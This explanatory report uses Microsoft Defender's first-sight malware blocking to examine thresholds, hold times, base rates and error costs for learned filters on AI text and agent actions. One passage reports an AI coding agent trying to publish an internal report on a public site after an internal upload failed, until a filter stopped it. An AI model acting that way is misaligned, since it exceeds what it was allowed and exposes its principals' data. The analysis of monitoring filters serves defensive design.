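# Block at First Sight: what machine-learned malware blocking shows about learned safety filters for AI

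## Blocking a file before it has been fully analysed

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the security program that comes with Windows, does much of its work by comparing files with descriptions of malicious software (malware) that analysts have already studied. A file that nobody has seen before matches none of these descriptions. Defender must still decide what to do with it while the user waits for it to open, before the program has run and shown whether it is harmful. Microsoft built a feature called block at first sight for this case. Machine-learning models predict whether the unknown file is harmful, and Defender can block it based on that prediction.

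Companies that run large AI models now face the same decision about text and actions. A chatbot's answer has to reach the user within seconds, and an AI agent (a model that runs commands on a computer on a user's behalf) can work for hours without anybody watching, so people cannot check everything first. These companies therefore also use trained models to screen it. In this report, a learned filter is a trained model that either allows or blocks a file, a piece of text or an action.

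By default, block at first sight let some unusual files run to avoid false alarms. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes one such file, which was new ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). Administrators could choose a stricter setting.

### Two errors and the counts behind them

A false positive is something harmless that a filter blocks. A false negative is something harmful that it lets through. Suppose that 10,000 new files reach a filter in a day and that 200 of them are malware. The counts might come out like this (the figures are invented):

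| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful files | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless files | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| All files | 229 | 9,771 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, here 49 of 9,800, or 0.5%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines both error rates the same way for a filter on an AI agent's commands.

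The rates are easy to confuse because each has its own denominator. A false-positive rate of 0.5% means that 0.5% of harmless files are blocked. The share of blocks that are mistakes can be much higher. In the table, 49 of the 229 blocked files are harmless, which is more than a fifth.

Most learned filters produce a score, often an estimated probability that the item is harmful, and somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. If they lower it, the filter catches some of the 20 files it used to miss but also blocks harmless files that used to get through. For a given model and stream of files, reducing one error rate usually increases the other, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The base rate is a property of the incoming files, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

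Nobody can fill in such a table at the time a file is blocked or allowed. People learn which row the file belongs to later, when analysts have examined it or a victim has complained. If the filter blocked the file outright, they may never learn this.

### From the PC to the cloud and back

In a 2017 account, Microsoft gave two reasons for the feature. The first was that about 96% of the malware files Defender detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer, largely because attackers alter each copy they send out. This figure counts each file equally, however many computers it reached, but it still means that for most malicious files, a description written after the first attack comes too late to protect anybody. The second was that new malware took four hours on average to achieve its purpose, and Microsoft says the ordinary method of sending new malware descriptions to customers'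 computers can take hours.

Defender first checks a file on the user's own PC, using a set of lightweight models that return a verdict within milliseconds. Microsoft lists separate models for the file types that attackers commonly abuse, including Windows programs, PowerShell and JavaScript scripts, Office macros and PDF files. Defender also uses older methods, including heuristic rules that look for traits a file shares with known malware, and an emulator that unpacks a program and runs it in simulation, since much malware is compressed or scrambled to get past a plain scan. Most files are checked only on the PC. In 2017 Microsoft said that queries to its servers were relatively rare and requests for the file itself rarer still, but it gave no figures for either.

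If a file looks suspicious but the local checks don't settle whether it is malware, Defender queries Microsoft's cloud protection service. The query includes the file's hash, a short string computed from the contents that works as a fingerprint. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* explains that the service uses the hash to check whether the file is new. The query also includes metadata, which is information about the file and its surroundings. Microsoft's examples include the file's size, who signed it, the web address it came from, the process that launched it, changes it has made to the system, the version of Windows and the locale. Microsoft says that the metadata contains no personal data and that Defender hashes file names before sending them.

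Several specialised models in the cloud then score this description of the file, and another model combines their scores into a single verdict to allow or block the file. Microsoft says some of these models are "monotonic" and hardened against adversaries. In a monotonic model, an added feature can raise the score but never lower it, so an attacker gains nothing by padding malware with innocent-looking material. The verdict often comes back within milliseconds. At this point the service has no copy of the file, so a block is a prediction based only on the description.

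When the metadata does not settle the question, Defender locks the file so that it cannot run and uploads a copy. By default, according to Microsoft, Defender automatically uploads only types of file that seldom contain personal information, such as .exe, .dll and .bat files, and asks the user before sending anything more likely to contain it. Block at first sight can stop macros, but Defender uploads those inside Word documents, which phishing emails often carry, only if an organisation has chosen to send all samples. Microsoft recommends that setting for security because, it says, many attacks begin with phishing. Choosing to send no samples turns block at first sight off and leaves the cloud service with only metadata.

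Once the copy arrives, deep neural networks classify its full contents. The service can also detonate the file, which means running it in an isolated machine and recording what it does. Other classifiers then assess the recorded behaviour. Detonation comes closest to showing what the program does when it runs, though a program can lie dormant while under observation. Microsoft promises a result "within seconds" from the full-content classifiers but gives no time for detonation.

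The verdict goes back to the PC, where Defender releases the file or blocks it. In an April 2017 case involving a new variant of the Spora ransomware, Microsoft logged eight seconds between the first query and the removal of the file. If the verdict is malware, Defender then blocks that file automatically for all its users, so one person's wait protects the rest. A mistaken verdict also applies to everyone. If the service wrongly classes a popular new program as malware, the program stops working on PCs that run Defender until somebody corrects the verdict. Microsoft says Defender blocks five billion threats a month, so even a very small share of wrong blocks would affect many people.

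According to Microsoft, block at first sight uses the cloud service only for programs, scripts and macros that users have downloaded from the Internet or that otherwise originate there. As of June 2026, *What is a cloud security scan?*, Microsoft's explanation for ordinary users, similarly says that Defender sets aside unfamiliar apps, programs, scripts or macros from the Internet. Windows tags downloaded files with a "mark of the web", which is one of the things that can prompt a query. A program copied from a colleague's USB stick would normally carry no such tag and so fall outside the feature. The models on the PC still scan it, and suspicious behaviour can still set off a metadata query.

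The feature has no switch of its own in the Windows Security app. It is on when cloud protection and automatic sample submission are both on, and off otherwise. Administrators have a separate control, which leaves the feature on by default, according to Microsoft's *Set-MpPreference*, the reference page for the command that changes Defender's settings.

### When the ten seconds run out

A hold stops an item for a limited time while it is examined further. Defender's hold lasts 10 seconds by default, and administrators can add between 1 and 50 seconds, for a maximum of one minute. Microsoft gave the same default and maximum in 2017, and neither had changed as of April 2026. Microsoft's *Policy CSP*, a reference for administrators who manage many computers at once, also lists the 60-second maximum and gives zero as the default for the extra time.

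If the cloud service has reached no conclusion about a file when the hold ends, the file probably runs. According to the 2017 account, Defender waits up to 10 seconds "before letting such suspicious files run", and the current page on the time-out likewise describes giving administrators more time to wait "before the file is allowed to run". Microsoft's general descriptions don't mention a time limit. In one, the file is locked, uploaded and analysed further, after which the cloud service allows or blocks it. In the other, a file in a synchronous check will not open until the cloud has given its verdict. Read alone, these descriptions imply that a file without a verdict stays locked, but they probably just omit the time-out.

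Engineers call this failing open. Defender treats an undecided file as harmless once the time is up, so a correct verdict of "malicious" that arrives after eleven seconds is still a false negative for the first user. The late verdict protects the next person who meets the file. On the first PC, another part of Defender monitors running programs and can block certain kinds of behaviour, but ransomware can do a lot of damage before that happens.

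Microsoft could instead have kept undecided files locked. Then every slow analysis of a harmless program would have produced a false positive, and every failure of the connection or the cloud service might have locked people out of their new software. A company that ships one default to every Windows user would have good reason to avoid that.

Extending the hold to a minute can reduce the misses with fairly little inconvenience. It gives the service time for more analysis without lowering the score at which it blocks, so the main drawback is the wait. Someone who opens a harmless but unfamiliar program may have to wait 60 seconds before it opens. The longer hold helps only with files on which more analysis would change the answer. A file that quickly receives a score just under the threshold gets through either way.

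Microsoft distinguishes the synchronous check from an asynchronous one, in which the file opens while the cloud analysis is still running. With an asynchronous check, the user does not have to wait, but the check cannot prevent the first moments of an attack.

### The five cloud protection levels

Administrators can also change how readily Defender blocks. Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* describes five levels, and Microsoft covers the same five in its policy reference in rather more direct language. Put together, the two descriptions come to this:

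| Level | What Defender does | What Microsoft says about false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Strong detection | No increase in the risk of detecting legitimate files |
| Moderate | Delivers a verdict only for high-confidence detections | Nothing |
| High | Blocks unknown files aggressively while limiting the load on the PC | A greater chance of them |
| High+ | Blocks unknown files aggressively and adds further protection measures, which may slow the PC | May increase the chance of them |
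| Zero tolerance | Blocks all unknown executables | Nothing |

Neither page gives a false-positive rate for any level, so an administrator who moves from the default to High knows that more harmless files will probably be blocked but has to try it to find out how many. The claim that the default does not increase the risk of false positives is also vague. It cannot mean that the default produces none, and the page does not say what baseline the risk is compared with.

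It is unclear how strict the Moderate level is. Its number in the policy settings places it between the default and High, which suggests it is slightly stricter than the default, but it acts only on high-confidence detections, which sounds more cautious about blocking. Intune, the tool Microsoft recommends for managing these settings, doesn't offer Moderate. Administrators can find it only in the older Group Policy editor, and most of them can probably ignore it.

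Under zero tolerance, Defender blocks every unknown program without having to predict whether it is malicious. For unknown executables, the false-negative rate is therefore zero and the false-positive rate is 100%, which may be why neither page warns about false positives for this setting. The setting could suit a machine that runs the same few programs for years, such as a cash register. It would presumably be close to unusable for a company that writes its own software, because each new build is a file that nobody has seen before.

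Some organisations set the level above the default. The US Defense Department's security guide for Defender requires High and rates a failure to set it as a medium-severity finding, according to the version of 17 February 2026 reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must set cloud protection level to High* (2026). Microsoft's instructions for customers evaluating the product also tell them to select High, and to add the full 50 seconds to the hold, which makes the wait six times the default. This is a reasonable way to show what Defender can do, but the detection and false-positive figures from such a trial don't carry over to a PC with default settings.

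The level and the hold are separate controls. A longer hold makes people wait longer, while a stricter level blocks more harmless files, which somebody in the IT department then has to sort out by hand.

### Where the filters on AI systems sit

A text filter is a learned filter that can check what users ask an AI model, what the model answers, or both. In Foundry, its platform for building applications on AI models, Microsoft offers four points at which classifiers can scan for risks. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that sort text on violence, hate, sex and self-harm into four severity levels, from safe to high, with a default threshold of medium for both prompts and answers. According to Microsoft, the application gets an error if the filter flags a prompt, and the text breaks off if it flags an answer. Because an answer arrives piece by piece, a service can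 also hold text until it has been scanned, much as antivirus software holds a file. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that Amazon's service does this by default with each chunk of text, and offers an asynchronous mode as an alternative. Anthropic uses a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious items to one that needs more. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first filter works from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces text. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the second evaluates the answer in the context of the whole conversation, because classifiers that examined answers in isolation had left weaknesses. All of these filters can stop a request before the model answers it, or stop all or the rest of an answer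 before it reaches the user, but they can't control what a person does with text that got through.

An action filter is a learned filter that checks the commands an AI agent tries to run before they are executed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, file reads and edits inside the user's project skip the filter, while shell commands, web requests and file changes elsewhere on the machine go through it unless a narrow rule already allows them. The filter sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot influence the verdict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists actions the filter has stopped inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. The filter became the default for new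 Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in late October the company began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes a similar filter in Defender, which inspects the tool calls of agents built in Copilot Studio, the company's kit for making them, and blocks suspicious ones before they run. The time limit is much shorter than for files. Microsoft tells developers that if the agent receives no verdict within one second, it proceeds as if the call had been allowed, though administrators can change this default so that a missing verdict blocks the request. Microsoft's example of a call worth blocking is an email to a customer with an outsider's address in the blind-copy field, which nobody can recall once it has been sent.

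## What error costs and base rates imply for a threshold

Somebody has to choose the score at which each of these filters blocks. Anyone who can quantify how bad the two kinds of error are can work it out by a standard method. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the loss from a miss (a harmful item gets through) and F the loss from a wrong block. The losses can be in money, hours or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both.

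Allowing the item goes wrong only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × M. Blocking it goes wrong only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for classifiers in general. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer had published the same rule decades earlier for deciding when to treat a patient.

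The right threshold depends only on how bad a wrong block is relative to a miss. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, 90% if a wrong block is nine times as bad as a miss, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block. According to Microsoft, Defender's cloud service required a score of at least 90% by default in 2017, which is why the Bad Rabbit ransomware got through with a score of 81.6%. Microsoft doesn't claim to have derived the 90% figure by weighing the two errors. Treating a wrong block as nine times as bad as a miss seems strange for ransomware, though a wrong verdict that reaches every Defender user could do a lot of harm.

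The formula also works backwards, which helps when nobody can put a number on how bad each error is. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start from the probability p and work out how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify acting. The ratio is (1 − p) / p. In one of their cases, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing any. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and Nixon and colleagues think it would not be.

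All this assumes that p is a real probability and that M and F are the same for every item, but neither is usually true of a learned filter.

### Scores that are not probabilities

A filter's scores are calibrated if about 90% of the items that score 90% are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Models that rank items well are often poorly calibrated. Elkan's example is naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older type, which tend to rank items correctly but assign probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability and using that score as the threshold.

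*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same fault in language models used as moderators. Six general-purpose models were tested on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and all six were overconfident. Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which converts each score p to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and divides by a number fitted to that model. Dividing by a number above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. A raw score of 99% would fall to 85% with a divisor of 2.7 and to 62% with a divisor of 9, both below a 90% threshold.

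Hu reports that the correction changed none of the models' decisions. It couldn't, because the models flagged whatever scored above 50%, and temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%. At a threshold of 90% or 1%, it could change many decisions.

Models built specifically for moderation can have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but that their confidence estimates were less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. In the same tests, it also counted wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence, which a 90% threshold does not stop.

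Scores also depend on the base rate. Suppose that a model is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful, and is then used on traffic in which 1% are. In the test set, an item that scores 90% has odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful. In the traffic, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the item's odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Elkan proves the general version of this correction. It assumes that harmful and harmless items each look the same as they did in the test set, which is a strong assumption when attackers keep changing what they send.

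### Costs that differ from item to item

Elkan illustrates unequal costs with a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%. For a $5,000 payment the threshold is about 2.3%, so the bank should refuse even if the payment is 97% likely to be honest.

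Using one threshold for every subject in a text filter would be the corresponding mistake, because helping someone write an insult is much less serious than helping them make a nerve agent. A low threshold for the most dangerous subjects blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic does deliberately with the safety margin in its model Claude Fable 5.

The balance can also differ between products. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, describes a Gmail spam filter that wrongly catches 0.05% of good emails and lets through 0.1% of spam, because users would rather delete some spam than lose an important message. He wants the opposite balance for account recovery, where a classifier decides whether someone who has lost access gets back in, because a hacker who is missed gets the account.

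Bursztein also uses made-up figures to show that each further cut in one error rate raises the other by more. Lowering one rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and lowering it again to 0.1% raises the other to 2%. If harmful and harmless items are equally common, the first cut is worthwhile when each error it avoids is at least 1.2 times as bad as each error it adds, but the second requires a ratio of nearly 16.

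### What a hold is worth

Defender can also hold a file while it checks further. If p = 0.816 and the costs fit a 90% threshold (F = 9 for a false block and M = 1 for a miss), allowing the file has an expected cost of 0.816, and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.184 × 9 = 1.656. Allowing the file is therefore better than blocking it, even though it is probably malware. If a hold always ended in a correct verdict, its only cost would be the delay, so holding would be better than allowing whenever the delay cost less than 0.816, or about four-fifths of a miss. A few seconds' wait presumably costs far less than that.

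Holding a file is most useful near the threshold, where allowing and blocking both have high expected costs. If the delay costs 0.1, holding has a lower expected cost than either alternative for every probability between 10% and about 99%. Doctors reason the same way about tests. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, when a further test is available, the single treatment threshold becomes two, and it is best to test first if the probability lies between them. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* notes that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. Similarly, if a filter blocks at 90%, further analysis that moves a file from 82% to 88% doesn't change whether the file is blocked.

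A time limit makes the hold less valuable. Defender lets the file run if no verdict arrives in time, so the hold prevents a miss only when the verdict on a harmful file arrives before the limit. If that happens a quarter of the time, the hold is worthwhile only when the harm from the delay is less than a quarter of 0.816, or 0.204. If the analysis takes several minutes and the hold lasts at most one, the delay doesn't protect the first user. Malware authors can cause this by writing programs that stay dormant during analysis.

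At these costs, Defender does better to let the file run when time runs out than to keep it locked. The probability that the file is malicious is still 0.816, so the expected cost is 1.656 for locking it and 0.816 for letting it run. Failing open is thus consistent with a 90% threshold. For an AI agent about to do something irreversible, with M = 99 and F = 1, the same probability gives an expected cost of 0.184 for blocking the action and 80.784 for allowing it, so the action should stay blocked.

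Human review is a slower and more expensive kind of hold. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated its cost for content moderation by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly wage. They estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when errors drive customers away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. On those figures, even a perfectly accurate review saves money only when the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

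Their own formula favors review more. It penalizes each error that gets through and also credits each error that reviewers catch, which counts the same benefit twice and lowers the break-even point to 32%. Elkan warns about this kind of mistake, in which the entries in a cost table are measured from different baselines.

### Base rates

The threshold settles what to do with a single item. How many of a filter's blocks are mistakes depends heavily on the base rate as well. Here are two filters, each screening a million items:

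| | 1% harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 10,000 | 10 |
| Share of harmful items caught | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful items blocked | 9,500 | 9.5 on average |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harmless items blocked | 990 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 91% | about 2% |

Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. The filter in the right-hand column has half the false-positive rate, yet about 98% of the items it blocks are harmless, because it screens far more harmless items for each harmful one.

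People tend to overlook base rates, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how base rates affect software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are signs of an attack. Even if the software catches every such record, only 66% of alarms are real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. Lowering the detection rate to 70% makes much less difference, since 58% of alarms are still real at the lower false-positive rate. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system.

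Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. A few systems came close to it, but several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He admits that his base rates are subjective. The exact percentages depend on them, but the general result holds whenever attacks are rare enough.

He was partly concerned about staff, because he expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm. One proposed remedy is to wait for more evidence, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait before acting on an alarm. A filter that blocks automatically keeps acting on its alarms however many are false, so the burden falls on the people whose harmless files or requests it stops.

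A filter with low precision can be worth using. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, but a false alarm is a small inconvenience, and fire alarms save lives. The filter with 2% precision stops 9.5 harmful items and wrongly blocks about 500 harmless ones, so it is better than no filter if a miss does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrong block. A calibrated filter with a 90% threshold could never have such low precision, because everything it blocks is at least 90% likely to be harmful. If harmful items become rarer, it blocks fewer items and misses a larger share of the harmful ones.

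Base rates in real AI use can be very low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A filter that caught 95% of these messages with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would have a precision of about 16% for psychosis or mania and 49% for suicidal thinking. OpenAI accepts that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of such conversations.

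Summary scores can hide all this. *If you're presenting a classifier that detects misalignment* criticises the use of AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The classifiers it discusses scored between 97% and 99%, and meaningful differences appeared only in graphs limited to false-positive rates below 5%. Even that range is wide, since a 5% rate would mean nearly 50,000 wrong blocks in a million mostly harmless items.

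Hu uses base rates and error costs to find which of his six models has the lowest expected cost. When at most 5% of items are harmful, he prefers OLMo-2-7B, a small open model that misses 54% of harmful items but wrongly flags only about 10% of harmless ones. He doesn't compare the models with having no filter. If 1% of items are harmful and each error of either kind has a cost of 1, OLMo's expected cost is about 0.10 per item, compared with 0.01 for letting everything through. At that base rate, a miss has to be about 20 times as bad as a wrong block before any of the six is worth using. But the benchmarks include harmless items chosen to look harmful, so the models would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

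### Rare catastrophes

Several writers on disasters object to using expected cost. Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argues that averaging treats catastrophes and minor events alike. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Catastrophic risks*, says that standard expected-utility theory is insensitive to rare events, however important they are. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* adds that rational people are normally risk averse, so the expected number of deaths is a poor measure of whether a risk is acceptable.

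The formula can account for catastrophes if M is raised. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to about one in a million. But using one average M for every request goes wrong. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 misses are each as bad as one wrong block, and the other is as bad as a million. The average M is about 101, which is far too high for the ordinary misses and far too low for the catastrophe. Haimes proposes using conditional expectations, which average over a chosen range of outcomes, such as the worst ones. For a filter, this suggests a separate M and threshold for requests that could lead to a catastrophe.

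That M is hard to estimate. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, argues that we can learn little from finite data about the most extreme outcomes, and that this uncertainty can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His subject is climate change, but a company that has never had a catastrophic miss is in a similar position. It may not know whether M is ten thousand or ten million times F, so the threshold could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million.

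At such levels, the estimate of p is doubtful too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A classifier's very low scores have the same weakness, because the model that produced them may be wrong. If M is high enough, no score is reliably below the threshold, and following the formula means blocking everything. The company then has to decide whether to offer the service at all.

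Some researchers avoid deciding how many wrong blocks are as bad as one missed attack. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) measures the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless requests allowed separately. A company could limit the share of attacks missed, then allow as many harmless requests as possible within that limit. Choosing the limit still implies a comparison between the two errors. If a stricter limit would stop one more attack for every 500 extra wrong blocks and the company rejects it, the company has decided that a miss is less bad than 500 wrong blocks.

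## Microsoft's own accounts of first-sight blocking

In three case reports from 2017 and 2018, Microsoft's Defender team described how the threshold and the ten-second hold performed on particular files. Defender stopped the malware in two cases. In the third, it let the Bad Rabbit ransomware run on nine computers. The Bad Rabbit report is the most informative of the three because it includes the scores.

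### Spora: eight seconds

On 20 April 2017 a Windows 10 Home user visited an online learning site that an attacker had compromised. A pop-up window claimed that a font was missing and offered an update. The update was a new variant of the Spora ransomware, under the name "Chrome font.exe". The checks on the PC did not recognise the file but found it suspicious enough to lock it and query the cloud service. Microsoft published the log:

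| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:53:21 | The cloud service receives the query, finds the file new and suspicious, asks for a copy and tells the PC to keep the file locked |
| 03:53:23 | The upload finishes |
| 03:53:28 | The service classifies the file as malware and sends the PC a signature for it |
| 03:53:29 | The PC reports that it has removed the file |

The first assessment took 312 milliseconds. The classifier that examined the copy then estimated the chance of malware at above 95%, which was a strong reason for blocking.

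Defender waits ten seconds for a verdict by default, and the PC removed the file eight seconds after the query. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the ten seconds start at the query. If they do, an upload four seconds slower would have let the ransomware run. Microsoft doesn't mention any other customers that this verdict protected.

### Bad Rabbit: nine victims in 14 minutes

At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe from a malicious website, thinking it was a Flash player update. The file was the Bad Rabbit ransomware, which Microsoft calls Tibbar. Cloud models that used the file's metadata scored it as suspicious, but not enough to block it, so Defender locked the file and uploaded a copy. Within a few seconds, a deep neural network gave an 81.6% probability that it was malware. The threshold for blocking was 90%, so Defender released the file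 and it ran.

The ransomware also ran on the computers of eight other customers, in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Bulgaria. Meanwhile, the cloud service detonated its copy and recorded what it did to the system. A network that used both this record and the file's contents scored the file at 90.7%, and the service began to block it. At 11:31 a tenth customer, in Ukraine, downloaded the ransomware, and Defender stopped it immediately. After that, the file's hash was enough to block it.

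The nine infections were probably one error repeated nine times. Sharing verdicts between customers spreads misses as well as protection, so if all nine people downloaded the same file, a score that was too low to block it for the first person was also too low for the rest until new evidence arrived.

The second score exceeded the threshold by only 0.7 points. If it had been 89%, Defender would presumably have kept releasing the file until an analyst or another model caught it. It is also hard to tell how much of the increase came from detonation, because the two scores came from classifiers with different inputs and Microsoft published nothing about how well calibrated either was.

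As Microsoft points out, a stricter setting could have protected the first user at the initial score, but it would also have blocked any harmless files that scored between, say, 80% and 90% that day. If the scores were calibrated, between 10% and 20% of the files in that band would have been harmless, but the total number of files in the band is not public. Microsoft also suggests a longer hold, which may not have helped here because the detonation result arrived at some point in those 14 minutes and the longest possible hold is one minute.

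Microsoft had some evidence that false alarms drive customers away. *VB2017 preview* (Grooten, 2017) describes a study in which the Microsoft researchers Holly Stewart and Joe Blackbird used data from customers' computers to find out which errors led people to switch to another antivirus program. *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Stewart, 2017) reports that 3.4% of customers left after a false positive, 2.3% after a miss and 2.1% after neither. A false positive therefore raised the rate of leaving by 1.3 percentage points, 6.5 times the 0.2-point increase from a miss. Using that ratio in the threshold formula gives a blocking threshold of about 87%, which is close to Microsoft's 90% and still too high to stop Bad Rabbit.

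The match may be a coincidence, and the figures are rough. People who run into false positives may also be more likely to install unusual software and switch programs anyway, while people whose antivirus missed something may never find out. Departures also measure the harm an error does to Microsoft, which can differ greatly from the harm to the customer. For example, someone who loses their photographs to ransomware but keeps Defender is not counted.

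### Emotet: a thousand attempts in half an hour

At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a Windows 7 user in North Carolina became the first target of a new campaign to spread Emotet, a family of malware that steals banking details. Over the next 30 minutes the campaign targeted more than a thousand users, and Microsoft says Defender protected all of them.

On the PC, Defender ran the program in simulation, and a model made up of 20 decision trees classified the sequence of processor instructions. Each tree applies a series of tests to the file's features and ends in a weighted vote for "clean" or "malware". The combined vote pointed strongly to malware, so the PC sent the cloud service a detailed description of the file. The description included the file's behaviour in the simulation, its size, the tool that had compressed it, and fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when a file changes slightly.

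About 30 models in the cloud, some using millions of features, ran in parallel on such descriptions, and at least nine classified the file as malware. The service then sent the PC an instruction to block it. Microsoft received a copy of the file less than a minute after the first encounter, and deep neural networks classified it as Emotet, but Defender had stopped the attack without the copy.

The nine models may not have been a minority of those able to judge the file, because some of the other 21 may handle only scripts or documents. Microsoft published neither the other models' verdicts nor the scores. Microsoft says it keeps its larger models in the cloud because attackers can repeatedly test malware against a copy of Defender on their own computers without anyone noticing, but to test it against the cloud models they have to send queries that Microsoft can see.

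### Malware that appears only once

The figure of 96% that Microsoft gave for malware found on only one computer is a share of files. Stewart also gives shares of encounters, so that malware counts more if more computers meet it:

| Encounters per threat | Share of all encounters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 to 10 | 6% |
| 11 to 100 | 6% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 7% |
| More than 1,000 | 26% |

If both sets of figures describe the same malware, then for every 100 files, the 96 that appeared once would make up 55% of about 175 encounters. The other four files would account for the remaining 79, or roughly 20 each. Of the 175 encounters, 100 (57%) would be the first with that file, so only the verdict made then could protect anybody. A verdict from an earlier encounter could help only in the other 75 (43%).

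Bad Rabbit and Emotet are unusual because most malicious files reach only one customer. Both reached many computers within minutes, so Defender could apply what it had learned from one customer to the next.

A model can still learn from a file that never reappears. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied program files on computers running Norton, a competing antivirus product. Of the 800 malware families they examined, 31% spread only as files unique to one machine, and those families produced more than 80% of all such malicious files. A model that has learned a family's traits may recognise its next file, even though a list of known hashes cannot.

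Most files that nobody has seen before are harmless, despite the 96% figure. Across 100 million computers, Li and colleagues found that 94% of all program files were on only one machine, and that the harmless ones outnumbered the malicious ones by 80 to 1. Harmless files can be unique because some software compiles a separate version for each computer, and some writes a serial number or licence key into its own files, which changes the hash. In an earlier study of 20.7 million Windows machines, Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) likewise found that over half of all files appeared on a single system.

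With 80 harmless files for every malicious one, a filter that caught every malicious file and wrongly blocked one harmless file in 80 would be wrong in half its blocks. The ratio is probably lower for block at first sight, because it covers downloads and many of the unique harmless files are created on the PC. Microsoft has not published the ratio for downloads.

The 96% figure covers only files that Defender classed as malware. It excludes malware that Defender missed, and a rare harmless program that Defender blocked by mistake would probably count as malware seen once, unless somebody reported the error.

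### What the case reports leave out

Microsoft chose these three cases, and its Emotet report says the cloud service handles billions of queries and makes millions of blocks a day, so they are almost no evidence of how often Defender classifies a new file correctly. The Bad Rabbit report is more credible than the other two in one respect, because a company has little reason to invent nine infected customers. But the outbreak was already in the news, and Microsoft used the case to show how detonation had ended the gap in protection.

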